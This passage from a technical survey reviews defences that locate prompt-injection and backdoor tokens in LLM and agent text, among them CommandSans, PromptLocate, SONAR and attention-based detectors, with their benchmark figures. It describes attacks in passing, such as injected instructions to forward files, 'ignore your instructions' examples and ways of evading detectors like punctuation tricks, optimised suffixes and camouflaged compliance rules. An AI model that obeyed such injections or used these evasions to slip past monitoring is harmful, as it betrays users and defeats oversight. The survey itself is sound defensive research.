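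The method needs token probabilities from both models, control over how the suspect model generates text, and a reference model that uses the same tokenizer. The reference model can have a backdoor too, as long as a different attacker planted it. A more important limit is that both models receive the same prompt. If the attack is an instruction in that prompt and the weights are clean, the reference model may also assign high probability to the malicious tokens.

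Evidence from agents is less encouraging. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) applied CleanGen's analysis of token probabilities to multi-step agents. Even when the backdoor controlled the agent, the tokens the attacker wanted were on average only slightly more probable than others, and not consistently across tasks. The paper attributes this to malicious effects that appear late and mix with benign reasoning, memory and tool results. The test was preliminary and reported average probabilities, so a few tokens could still have had very high ratios.

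STAR, which Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, designed for attacks through the prompt, needs no reference model. It compares the probability of each reasoning token with and without the model's input $I$:

$$s_t=\log\frac{P(y_t\mid I,y_{<t})}{P(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ now contains only the reasoning so far. A trigger in the input can make the model write a fluent but strange step in its reasoning, which the same model would be unlikely to write without that input. STAR adds up the scores with a running sum, using $c=2$ and a threshold of 8.5. It skips the first ten tokens because the probability without the input is unstable while there is little text to go on. With these settings, three consecutive tokens that are each 200 times as probable with the input are enough for an alarm, so STAR can in principle catch a short span.

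The tests used reasoning from four models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on questions about arithmetic, common sense and letter manipulation. Triggers in the user's prompt or the system prompt led the models to wrong answers. On the two smallest models, STAR detected at least 98.8% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, for every attack type and dataset. Its results varied more on the larger models, where it detected 66% of one attack type on Qwen3 32B in the letter task and 53% of another on Llama 3.3 70B in an arithmetic task. Onion, an older method that deletes input words one at a time and measures the change in perplexity, often performed close to chance.

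A fixed threshold did not suit every text. For the attack through the system prompt on Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was above 0.99 on all five datasets, but the F1 score at the standard threshold was only 61 to 75%.

Park and colleagues also tried an attack that distorts the reasoning from the first words, while STAR is still skipping tokens. They argue that evading STAR this way lowers the attack's success rate, and it usually did. But on multi-step reasoning questions with Qwen3 32B, the attack succeeded slightly more often than before, and STAR caught only 25% at a 5% false positive rate.

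STAR needs access to the model's token probabilities, which providers have but most customers don't, and one extra pass through the model. On Llama 3 8B, that pass took 0.21 seconds for an arithmetic question, compared with almost nine seconds for Onion.

STAR would also be harder to use on the research agent's answer, because it measures how strongly the input affected a token, and a good answer ought to depend on its input. A company name copied from a web page is far more probable with the page than without it, and an instruction that the user asked for is far more probable with the user's request than without it.

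### Probable instructions

In the running example, the malicious span is a fluent request to forward a file. If its tokens have an average probability of about 0.3, their surprisal is around 1.2, lower than the average of 2 assumed for the benign text. A benign web address might have far higher surprisal than the malicious span. Any threshold low enough to flag the span would also flag much of the rest of the response.

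*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attacks. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. The filter's designers had already said that it fails on prompts written by people.

Malicious text can even be unusually probable. *ConfGuard* (2025) uses this to detect backdoors that make a model recite a fixed output. It stops generation when the model gives very high probability to too many output tokens in a row. Benign text, such as a standard licence notice, also contains such runs, so a malicious span of ten tokens may be too short to stand out.

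A low probability does not show that an attacker changed the recipient in a tool call, because the address of a new accountant whom the user wants to contact is improbable too. Malicious instructions can also be probable when they are fluent, so a detector for them has to recognise what the reader is being instructed to do. Models trained to tag instructions take this approach.

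## Training a model to tag instruction tokens

Labelled examples can teach a model to recognise instructions, however fluent and probable they are. Identifying the tokens that tell an AI system to do something is easier from the text alone than judging whether the text is malicious, because the wording usually shows that something is a request, while malice depends on what the user wants. Das and colleagues start from an old rule of computer security, that data should not contain executable instructions. If a web page or an email should not instruct an AI system, a defender can remove every such instruction, malicious or not.

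### How CommandSans labels tokens

The email from *CommandSans* described earlier contains two steps for its human reader and a command for an email assistant. A correct tagger marks only the words meant for the assistant. After the software deletes those words, the email still makes sense to its human reader, apart from a stray "Note:" above the signature.

To make training examples, Das and colleagues had GPT-4 put markers around instructions to an AI assistant in existing texts. They told it to count questions, polite requests and statements about how the assistant should behave as instructions, but not sentences clearly meant for people or quoted examples of prompts. They checked 100 labelled texts from each run by hand and found that on average fewer than 5% were mislabelled. They trained their first tagger on 4,000 texts, half from a collection of tool-calling tasks and half from general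 requests to language models, with no attacks among them. They trained a second tagger on the same texts plus more than 5,000 synthetic tool outputs, many with an injection inserted.

Both taggers are versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a small model that reads text but doesn't generate any. For each token $t$, the tagger outputs $p_t$, the probability that the token belongs to an instruction for an AI system. With $y_t=1$ for tokens inside the markers and $y_t=0$ for the others, training minimises

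$$L=-\sum_t\bigl[w_1\,y_t\log p_t+w_0\,(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\bigr].$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_0$ are inversely proportional to how common each label is. If 2% of the training tokens belonged to instructions, as in the running example, each instruction token would count 49 times as much as a benign one. Without the weights, a tagger could reach 98% accuracy by never tagging anything.

The tagger processes up to 512 tokens at once and splits longer texts into overlapping windows. Its score for a token can therefore use the words that follow it, unlike a probe or surprisal score in a left-to-right model. This helps it tag the first words of an instruction, which can look harmless. The method also needs no aggregation rule, because the software deletes the tagged tokens and passes on the remaining text.

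GPT-4 could do the tagging, but an attacker could then write instructions to the tagger. In an example from Das and colleagues, the attacker writes in an email that whoever is looking for instructions should skip the text between certain markers, and GPT-4 returns the email untagged. A small model that can't follow instructions is less vulnerable to this attack.

### What deletion did to attacks

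All the tests used model inputs, such as tool outputs and emails. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Benchmark and model | No defence | First tagger | Second tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| AgentDojo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| BIPIA, GPT-4o | 57.1% | 13.8% | 26.5% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4 | 46.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
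| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| SEP | 68.3% | 8.8% | 5.7% |

InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench test agents that use tools, and SEP tests whether a model obeys a question hidden in its data. For Agent Security Bench, the figures with the defense in place are estimates that count an attack as successful whenever the tagger failed to remove the injection from a tool output.

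Training on injections helped greatly on InjecAgent but made the tagger worse on BIPIA, so the results depend on how closely the test resembles the training texts. On BIPIA's questions about code, both taggers reduced attack success only slightly, from 35.5% to 35.0% with the first and 33.0% with the second, because they removed the instruction but left the malicious code that came with it. Such code in an agent's response would be dangerous if software executed it.

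Das and colleagues also trained a similar model to tag malicious text instead of instructions. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it reduced attack success only to 21.9%. But that model was not trained on the 4,000 ordinary texts, so the switch from tagging instructions to tagging malicious text may not explain the whole gap. A closer comparison used largely the same attack prompts with different labels. When scored against GPT-4's instruction labels, the instruction tagger reached an F1 of 0.95 on AgentDojo and the malice tagger 0.65, but both reached about 0.69 on Agent Security Bench.

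The tagger doesn't have to find every token to stop an attack. On AgentDojo, the second tagger found 90.5% of the tokens that GPT-4 had labelled as instructions. On emails written by human attackers it found only 66.7%, yet 1.7% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 34.4% without a defence. These attackers knew how the system worked and could see which parts of their emails it deleted, but they faced only the first tagger, against which 2.8% of attacks succeeded. Most of the successful emails broke up words with punctuation. The researchers then trained the second tagger on text containing random characters, and it stopped those emails, but nobody had a chance to adapt their attacks to it.

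### What deletion did to useful work

Das and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks an agent completed without any attack on only two of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | No defence | First tagger | Second tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 69.1% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| AgentDojo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
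| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 73.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Agent Security Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The paper describes the effect on AgentDojo as no significant drop. Out of 97 tasks, Gemini completed eleven fewer with the first tagger, while GPT-4o completed five more. There is no obvious reason why deleting text from clean tool outputs should help GPT-4o, so changes of several tasks may be chance. This makes it hard to tell whether the tagger caused a small loss.

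Deleting the tagged tokens disrupted ordinary tasks far less than stopping the agent. A conventional injection detector that stopped the agent at every alarm reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, but the agents then completed only 7 to 9% of their ordinary tasks. A false alarm from the tagger removes some words instead of ending the task.

### Finding the rest of the injection

An injection may include data as well as an instruction. In one experiment by Jia and colleagues, the attacker asks which of two sentences complains about poor quality and then supplies the sentences, disguising both the question and the sentences as product reviews. A tagger might delete only the question and leave a false complaint among the genuine reviews. PromptLocate searches for both the instruction and the data in text that a detector has already flagged.

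It first splits each sentence into segments, cutting between neighbouring words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity below a threshold. The researchers tried five thresholds and chose zero.

The second step finds segments with injected instructions. It adapts DataSentinel, a detector that prompts a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the text has probably interfered. Jia and colleagues trained this detector further on partial texts, but it still missed 63% of contaminated segments when run on one segment at a time, since a fragment of an instruction may not stop the model from repeating the key. PromptLocate therefore tests segments together. It finds the smallest $i$ for which segments 1 to $i$ trigger the detector, marks segment $i$ as contaminated, removes it and repeats the search until the remaining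 text no longer triggers the detector.

The third step looks for injected data between two marked segments, or after the last one. Let $C$ be the user's instruction plus the clean text so far, $D_j$ the unmarked segments up to segment $j$, and $R_j$ the segments after $j$ in the same stretch. The inconsistency score is

$$\mathrm{CIS}(j)=\log P(R_j\mid C)-\log P(R_j\mid C,D_j),$$

with probabilities from GPT-2. A positive score means that $D_j$ makes the following text less likely, which suggests that $D_j$ doesn't belong there. PromptLocate removes the segments up to the first $j$ with a positive score, provided that the detector also passes what is left.

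If no $j$ qualifies, it removes the whole stretch, which can be everything from the last instruction to the end of the text. This default did little harm on the main benchmark because the injection always came last. In the running example, benign text may follow the malicious span, so the default could delete the rest of the answer.

That benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, consists of short language tasks such as spam detection and summarisation. Between 98% and 100% of the words PromptLocate marked were injected, depending on the attack, and it found 95 to 99% of all injected words. Results on AgentDojo's tool outputs varied more between environments.

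| AgentDojo environment | Marked words that were injected | Injected words found | Attack success before and after removal | Task success when clean and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98% | 96% | 65%, 0% | 81%, 81% |
| Travel | 86% | 94% | 54%, 6% | 65%, 63% |
| Slack | 97% | 73% | 92%, 5% | 90%, 71% |
| Workspace | 86% | 90% | 23%, 6% | 68%, 63% |

In one Slack example, PromptLocate removed the command to send a link but left the fake sender's greeting and thanks. The attack no longer worked, although 30% of the injected words remained. Leftover words like these matter more for tracing an attack than for stopping it, but the lower task success on Slack suggests that they can also confuse the agent.

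Searching groups of segments helps most when an attacker splits an injection across several segments. In the experiment with product reviews, the attacker split one injection across three of each product's ten reviews. Against one type of attack, the adapted detector missed 32% of the contaminated reviews and flagged 44% of the genuine ones when it read each review separately. The group search reduced these rates to 2% and 1%. A similar search might find an instruction that a compromised agent spreads over several messages, but nobody has tested this.

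Jia and colleagues also tried eight attacks designed to evade localisation. The overlap between the marked and true injections averaged about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.96 for ordinary attacks. PromptLocate only searches text that a detector has flagged, and these tests assume that the detector has caught the attack. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) used an optimised suffix to get 96.5% of injections past the original DataSentinel detector.

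The same researchers retested PromptLocate on four kinds of BIPIA task, where it reduced average attack success only from 43.5% to 31.9%. They attribute the poor result to the detector having been trained on a different style of injection. Injection detectors often show this weakness when others retest them.

### Following the signal to neighbouring sentences

Datta and colleagues propose SONAR, which removes sentences that don't fit the trusted instruction, such as the user's request. It uses a natural language inference model, which reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second ($p_e$), contradicts it ($p_c$) or does neither. For the trusted instruction $I$ and each sentence $S_i$ in the retrieved text, SONAR computes

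$$a_i=p_e(I,S_i)-p_c(I,S_i),\qquad c_i=p_c(S_i,I).$$

Suppose the user asks for a summary of a company report. A sentence about revenue neither follows from this request nor contradicts it, so both numbers are near zero. A sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions and print "Hacked!" should have a low $a_i$ and a high $c_i$. SONAR expresses both as standard deviations from the text's own average and adds them:

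$$q_i=z(c_i)+z(-a_i).$$

A sentence becomes a seed if its $q_i$ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean or if the inference model classifies it as a command.

The method then adds adjacent sentences with low values of $a_i$ and deletes the whole run from the first to the last. It also deletes sentences up to two steps from a seed if strong implication scores link them to it. This can catch a line such as "Here is my response:", which is compatible with almost any request, through its link to a malicious neighbour.

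This spreading accounts for much of the protection. On AlpacaFarm, a set of requests with short external texts, attacks that told Llama 3 8B to ignore its instructions succeeded 1.4% of the time against the full method and 25.5% when SONAR deleted only the seeds. Removing just one of the two ways of spreading didn't change attack success there, so either one seems to be enough. Attacks that the researchers adapted to SONAR succeeded at most 2.4% of the time on this dataset. On the four kinds of BIPIA task, average attack success fell to 4.8%. Attacks again succeeded most often on code tasks, at 15.0%, and SONAR sometimes deleted too much of the code.

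SONAR always deletes at least one sentence from a text that has several, even if all of them are benign. On clean AlpacaFarm texts, this lowered task scores by 2.5 to 5.5 points across five models. The seed threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above the mean can't prevent these deletions in very short texts. None of $n$ values can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above their mean, so no sentence in a three-sentence text can reach the threshold. The AlpacaFarm texts averaged 2.2 sentences when clean and 3.2 with the simplest attack, so in many of these tests the seed must have come from the check for commands or from the rule that always removes the worst sentence.

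If the scores were normally distributed, about 7% of benign sentences would pass the threshold, or one or two in a 25-sentence answer from the research agent. The published algorithm deletes everything between the first and last seeds, so two false seeds far apart could make it delete most of a long answer. SONAR also deletes something from nearly every text, so a deletion is only weak evidence that the response is malicious.

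### Tokens, segments and sentences

An attacker can put an instruction and a finding in the same sentence, for example "Prices rose 4% in March, so forward the contract to this address". Deleting the whole sentence loses the finding, but a token tagger could remove only the instruction. Jia and colleagues measured how often this mixing occurs when an injection is inserted at a random point in a text. Of the sentences that contained injected words, 55% contained nothing else, compared with 72% for PromptLocate's shorter segments. The overlap with the true injection was 0.83 for sentences and 0.92 for segments.

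Cutting the text into single words did no better, with an overlap of 0.81, because the search gives PromptLocate's detector too little information at each step. CommandSans avoids this by reading the whole passage before it labels any token. It can still miss tokens, which could leave the verb and address of a malicious instruction in the text. PromptLocate tends to make mistakes at the start of an injection, because it marks the segment that finally triggers the detector and can leave a harmless-looking opening in place. SONAR can remove that opening through the opening's links to the seed, but it may also remove benign neighbours.

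Wrongly deleting a few tokens can change the meaning of a sentence. If a tagger removed "Do not" from "Do not forward this file", it would create the kind of instruction that the defender wants to block. Deleting the whole sentence would lose the warning without reversing it. However, deleting a whole sentence from a research answer could remove the only figure that the next agent needs.

PromptLocate took about 11 seconds per text on a low-end graphics processor, which is acceptable for investigating an alarm but slow for checking every message. SONAR averaged 0.04 to 0.33 seconds on a faster processor.

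### Commanding language and camouflaged claims

Contracts, regulations and company filings are full of commanding language. In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) suggests that a tagger like CommandSans may delete harmless phrases such as the legal "shall" or "management directs", because it doesn't take the professional field into account. Pai acknowledges having no experimental evidence for this hypothesis. Pai also writes that CommandSans causes no significant loss of utility in benign settings across five benchmarks, but Das and colleagues measured ordinary task completion on only the two in the table above. Neither benchmark consists of such professional documents, so the results don't show whether the hypothesis is right.

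PARSE gives limited evidence that commanding words need not cause false alarms. It tells a language model which field a document comes from, then has the model score each sentence for signs of injection. In 84 documents, legitimate sentences with words such as "shall" and "must" scored 0.022 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and other legitimate sentences scored 0.018. Injected sentences averaged 0.406. CommandSans's tagger isn't told the document's field, so it might do worse. But it learns to leave instructions to people untagged, and most uses of "shall" in a contract are addressed to people.

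Pai also objects that a camouflaged claim may contain no instruction to tag. An attacker could write, in the tone of the surrounding document, that final reports go to an outside auditor, and leave the agent to act on it. Pai says it is unknown how well CommandSans handles such attacks. In a related case from the study with human attackers, one of 360 submissions got past both taggers by presenting its demand as a compliance rule. Jia and colleagues concede a similar limit for PromptLocate. If the user asks whether a book review is positive, an attacker can change the answer by adding a complaint about the plot, and no method could easily tell this from an honest opinion.

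Camouflage was also difficult for PARSE, which rewrites suspicious sentences instead of deleting them. On 122 tasks built from excerpts of real documents, PARSE reduced attack success from 25.4% to 15.6%, but the share of useful tasks completed also fell, from 91.8% to 86.9%. The reduction in attack success was not statistically significant after correction for the number of defences compared. A language model wrote the attacks, and no human checked them.

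None of these methods has results on messages between agents. The rule behind CommandSans is hardest to apply there because honest agents also instruct each other. For example, deleting an honest request to send a report to a client would stop the report from going out. A defender could still use the tags to find the instructions in a message, then check each one against the user's request before deciding whether to delete it.

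## Finding the responsible tokens through attention

CommandSans recognises instructions by their wording, which does not show which of several instructions an agent will act on. The attention weights of the model that reads the text provide some of this information. They set how much each earlier token contributes to the computation for a later one, so a detector can use them to look for the tokens that led to an action, even when the wording is ordinary.

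### What attention weights measure

Each layer of an LLM contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into a token's activation. For token $i$, a head compares a vector $q_i$ with a vector $k_j$ for every token $j$ up to $i$. It turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to combine vectors $v_j$ that carry the tokens' information:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j.$$

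Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$. The attention probes described earlier use a similar formula, but with separate weights trained for detection.

Suppose the second agent in the running example obeys the malicious span and starts writing a call to its email tool. The outsider's address appears only in the span, and attention is the only part of a standard LLM that moves information between positions. Some attention heads must therefore carry the address from the span to the call, directly or through tokens in between. If the agent ignores the span, it can write its output without any information from those ten tokens.

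In an ordinary prompt, the last token gives much of its attention to the user's instruction. In an attacked prompt, some of this attention moves to the injected instruction, which *Attention Tracker* (2024) calls the distraction effect. The detector of the same name averages the user's instruction's share of attention over selected heads and treats a low average as a sign of attack. *Weight Patching* (2026) found related behaviour in Llama models, where the heads most important for following instructions gave much more attention to instruction tokens than randomly chosen heads did, and much more than the same heads did before instruction training.

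In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared injections that a model followed with injections it ignored. They adapted several detectors to prompts with external content and measured how well each separated the two groups from 1,000 benign prompts. The table shows the AUROC for Attention Tracker and PIShield, a probe trained to detect injections in prompts.

| Model | Detector | Injections followed | Injections ignored |
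|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Attention Tracker | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Gemma 4 26B | PIShield | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention is therefore better suited to explaining an action than to screening text for every attempted attack. Part of the difference may come from wording. To get enough successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey added a sentence telling the model to treat the injected instruction as authoritative, and 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma contain such a sentence. Only 53 of the 800 on Qwen do, yet the difference is just as large there.

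### Why a high weight does not prove influence

A head can give a token a large weight but take little information from it, because the contribution also depends on the vector $v_j$. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention in almost any text. *AgentWatcher* warns about these and also notes that some tokens in a malicious instruction may receive very little attention. A head may also get the content of an instruction from the full stop after it, because that token's activation contains information about the preceding words.

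*MTA* (2026) points out that adding up all the attention each token receives gives early tokens higher scores, because more tokens come after them and can attend to them. The three detectors below avoid this bias by using only the attention from tokens that come after the whole text.

The pattern can also change with the type of text. Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.000 for all six models on the test tasks in *BASIS* (2026). In Kawasaki and Lee's *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), it averaged 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57, close to guessing, on AgentDojo's long tool outputs. In one model, 42% of the heads gave the user's task a larger share of attention under attack, the opposite of what Attention Tracker assumes. A classifier that learned a separate weight for each head from AgentDojo examples reached 0.94, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker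 with the same training data. These figures are rough because AgentDojo supplied only 51 samples.

To show that a span caused an action, a defender would have to remove the span, run the agent again and see whether the action changes. Gupta and Tembey call for such tests in future work.

### Labelling every token that an agent reads

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao et al., 2025) introduces Rennervate, which uses attention to decide whether each token in retrieved text belongs to an injection. Once the model has begun its response, Rennervate collects the attention that the first 32 response tokens give to each retrieved token, in every layer and head. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, this makes $32\times32\times32=32{,}768$ numbers per retrieved token.

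A classifier with fewer than a million parameters uses these numbers to classify the response. It combines them across response tokens and then across heads, with learned weights that favour the more informative tokens and heads. At each step it computes a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation, so it can use variation as well as the average.

Rennervate averages the classifier's scores over five neighbouring tokens, labels each token from the average, and flags the text if more than five consecutive tokens are labelled "injected". The averaging usually removes an isolated false alarm, and the ten-token span in the running example is long enough to be flagged. A five-token email address might be too short. If the malicious and benign tokens have equally strong scores with opposite signs, exactly five tokens keep the label, one fewer than the rule requires.

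To remove an injection, the software deletes all tokens labelled as injected and converts the rest back to text. The training data consisted of 95,000 injected and 5,000 benign texts, with the injected tokens marked. The injections contained simple questions, such as what the first month is called, so the researchers could recognise a successful attack from the model's answer. They tested detection on another 5,000 texts of each kind and removal on 1,000 injected texts.

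| Model | Benign texts flagged | Injected texts missed | Attack success before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM 6B | 1.20% | 0.70% | 85.9%, 0.1% |
| Dolly 7B | 2.42% | 1.82% | 72.1%, 0.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.54% | 0.30% | 84.9%, 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46% | 0.68% | 67.1%, 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84% | 0.42% | 60.8%, 0.2% |

These are small, older models, and the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts. On five combinations of unfamiliar tasks, accuracy was usually above 93%, but Rennervate missed 35.3% of the injections in one combination with Llama 3. After removal, 23.9% of those attacks still succeeded. An attacker who could rewrite each injection up to 20 times succeeded in 19% of cases on Llama 3 and in at most 1% on the other models.

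Removal did little damage on the main test set. An automatic judge preferred the answer from the cleaned text to the one from the original benign text in 44 to 47% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss. When the user's task was grammar correction, the figure dropped to between 2% and 17%. One wrongly deleted token can spoil a correction, and these injections also contained data that Rennervate did not fully remove. PromptLocate tries to solve this problem of leftover injected data.

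Zhong and colleagues also tested parts of the design on Dolly. Removing the averaging over five tokens lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks by 0.4 to 8.9 percentage points. Replacing the token classifier with one that classified the whole text made little difference to detection overall, as accuracy rose slightly on the main test set and two of the unfamiliar combinations but fell on the other three. In this test, the clearer benefit of classifying individual tokens was that it made removal possible.

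In one missed attack, a news report contained the instruction "State the country known for the pyramids." The model did not follow it, and Rennervate labelled only two of the instruction's words. Such a miss is harmless as long as the model does not follow the instruction.

A defender could apply Rennervate to the research agent's answer as the second agent reads it, though Zhong and colleagues tested only retrieved text. The limit of 32 response tokens could then be a problem. If the second agent writes a long report before calling its email tool, its first 32 tokens may draw on the findings rather than the malicious span.

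### Ranking the parts of an agent skill

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anyone can publish one on a marketplace. CommandSans would be little use for checking skills, since almost everything in a skill is an instruction to an AI system. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) uses attention only to choose which parts of a skill to examine more closely.

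Their method, Locate-and-Judge, cuts the file into structural spans such as headings, paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. It gives the file to a reader model with only 0.5 billion parameters and asks it to understand the instructions without judging whether the skill is malicious. It then measures how much attention the tokens after the file give to each token in it, averages this over all heads in the last four layers, and adds up the results within each span. The $K$ highest-scoring spans go to a larger language model, the judge, which rates each one with a little surrounding text. The method uses the highest rating to decide whether to flag the skill.

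The researchers first tested the ranking on 21 skills into which they had inserted an attack. The table shows how often the malicious span was among the top $K$ under this ranking and under a ranking by suspicious keywords.

| Ranking | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 19% | 86% | 95% |
| Keywords | 48% | 86% | 86% |

With 21 skills, the difference between 86% and 95% is two skills. Attention did poorly at $K=1$ because legitimate instructions also receive a lot of attention. But the skills had 73 spans on average, so if one span were malicious, ten chosen at random would include it only about 14% of the time. A keyword search would miss an attack that contains none of its keywords, however large $K$ is.

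Increasing $K$ makes it less likely that the malicious span is left out, but it costs more and gives the judge more benign spans, any of which could cause a false alarm. In the test, the judge caught 10 of the 21 malicious skills when it rated every span, 11 when it rated only the top five, and 12 when it rated the top ten, with no false alarms among 120 benign skills. The ranking had put the malicious span in the top five for 18 skills, so in most of the misses at $K=5$, the judge saw the malicious span but failed to flag it.

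Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 real skills from three marketplaces with $K=5$. The judge read about 660 tokens per skill, compared with 1,878 when it read whole files, which cut the estimated cost from $76 to $34. The saving is useful but far smaller than the order of magnitude claimed in the paper's abstract.

Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills, including some that only the scan of whole files had found. They confirmed 131 as malicious and 27 as false alarms. Another 80 were tools for security testing, and 121 remained in dispute. The reported precision of 83% counts only the confirmed malicious skills and the false alarms. The confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all 359.

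Of the 131 malicious skills, Locate-and-Judge found 109 and the whole-file scan found 81. The difference was larger for the 82 skills that hid an attack behind a useful function, such as a credential backup that uploaded private keys. Locate-and-Judge found 68 of these and the whole-file scan found 37. Etteib and colleagues attribute this to dilution, meaning that the judge reading whole files had to find a short attack among pages of benign documentation. Nobody reviewed the skills that neither scan flagged, so the share of all malicious skills that each method finds is unknown.

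They also varied $K$ on 65 malicious and 13 benign skills from the review. With three spans, the judge caught 97% of the malicious skills and read 397 tokens per skill. It caught 83% with three random spans and 89% with whole files, which required reading 799 tokens per skill. Larger values of $K$ brought no further gain. This sample favours the method because a scan had already flagged all of these skills.

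The method is weak against very short attacks. Of the 22 malicious skills found only by scanning whole files, 13 contained a one-line installer that the parser had not separated from the surrounding text. Adding up attention also favours long spans. With the simple sum used for the marketplaces, a ten-token command needs ten times as much attention per token as a 100-token paragraph to get the same score.

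### Working back from a tool call

*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttnLocate, a method that starts from an agent's tool call and looks for the instruction that prompted it. AttnLocate averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer, then combines the layers, giving the most weight to those about two-thirds of the way through the model. It keeps only the attention from the call's tokens to the tokens of external content. For each external token, it computes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of this attention, along with a learned summary.

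A small neural network, adapted from methods that find objects in images, takes these values as input and predicts where the responsible span starts and ends. Predicting the boundaries directly avoids the scattered fragments that can result from classifying each token separately. The network also estimates whether the call depends on any such span. If it does, AttnLocate looks up who supplied the span and checks whether that source is authorized to request the action.

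Intersection-over-union (IoU) measures how closely the predicted span $P$ matches the true span $T$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|}.$$

Suppose the malicious span in the running example covers tokens 201 to 210 and a detector marks tokens 203 to 214. The two spans share eight tokens and together cover 14, so the IoU is $8/14\approx0.57$. Marking all 500 tokens would give 0.02. IoU weights all tokens equally, so a detector that marked the first six malicious tokens and missed a four-token address in the rest would score 0.6.

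The tests used tool descriptions from MCPTox and tool outputs from InjecAgent, two collections of attacks on agents. The table shows three of the models. Mean IoU covers only successful attacks, and the last two columns refer to the verdict on the tool call.

| Model | Where the attack was | Mean IoU | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, with reasoning | Tool descriptions | 0.858 | 93.8% | 8.7% |
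| Phi-4, with reasoning | Tool outputs | 0.792 | 96.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Tool descriptions | 0.739 | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Tool outputs | 0.706 | 96.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Tool descriptions | 0.692 | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Tool outputs | 0.801 | 98.4% | 2.9% |

Across all models and both collections, the mean IoU was 0.743 and the false positive rate was 6.7%. At that rate, an agent that makes many tool calls would trigger frequent false alarms.

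Attention sinks would have caused many more false positives, so Gao and colleagues gave extra weight in training to benign tokens that received more than ten times the average attention. The network learned to ignore these tokens. With Qwen3 8B, this reduced the false positive rate from 41.7% to 5.6%, while the detection rate fell only from 94.6% to 92.7%.

Performance was worse on longer contexts, with mean IoU falling from 0.81 for contexts of up to 256 tokens to 0.70 for those above 2,048, and the detection rate falling from 97% to 86%. These results come from networks trained separately for each model and collection. A network trained on attention from Qwen3 8B reached an IoU of only 0.66 on Phi-4, compared with 0.86 for one trained on Phi-4.

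The authority check suits messages between agents, where an instruction is not suspicious in itself. In the running example, the policy would have to specify whether the research agent may ask for files to be sent. If the policy allows this, AttnLocate would accept the malicious request even after locating it correctly.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the agent's model | What the agent must have written | Other models |
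|---|---|---|---|
| Rennervate | Attention weights | The first tokens of its response | A small trained classifier |
| Locate-and-Judge | None | Nothing | A small reader model and a judge |
| AttnLocate | Attention weights | A complete tool call | A small trained network |

AttnLocate has to wait for a complete tool call, but the software can hold the call until AttnLocate has checked it, so the check can come before any damage. Attention weights, like activations, are usually unavailable to API customers, and storing them can take a lot of memory. In a test by Kawasaki and Lee, peak memory use rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a 2,048-token prompt, although they note that keeping only the weights a detector needs would reduce this.

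Zhong and colleagues suggest running Rennervate on a separate open model when the agent's own is closed, and AgentWatcher allows the same substitution. The attention then shows which tokens influence the substitute, which may differ from those that influence the agent. For example, if the agent has a backdoor, the trigger phrase that controls it may have no effect on a substitute without the backdoor.

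A separate reader is also the natural choice when the malicious span targets a person. If the research agent's answer goes straight to the user, no second agent responds or calls a tool, so there is no later output from which to trace attention back to the span.

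## Learning token scores from response-level labels

CommandSans and Rennervate were trained on texts with the instruction or injection marked. Researchers can easily mark attacks they insert themselves, but most training data for detectors of harmful text record only whether a whole response is harmful. Several teams have built token-level detectors from such labels, but they tested these detectors on openly harmful content, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes, and not on instructions hidden in useful answers.

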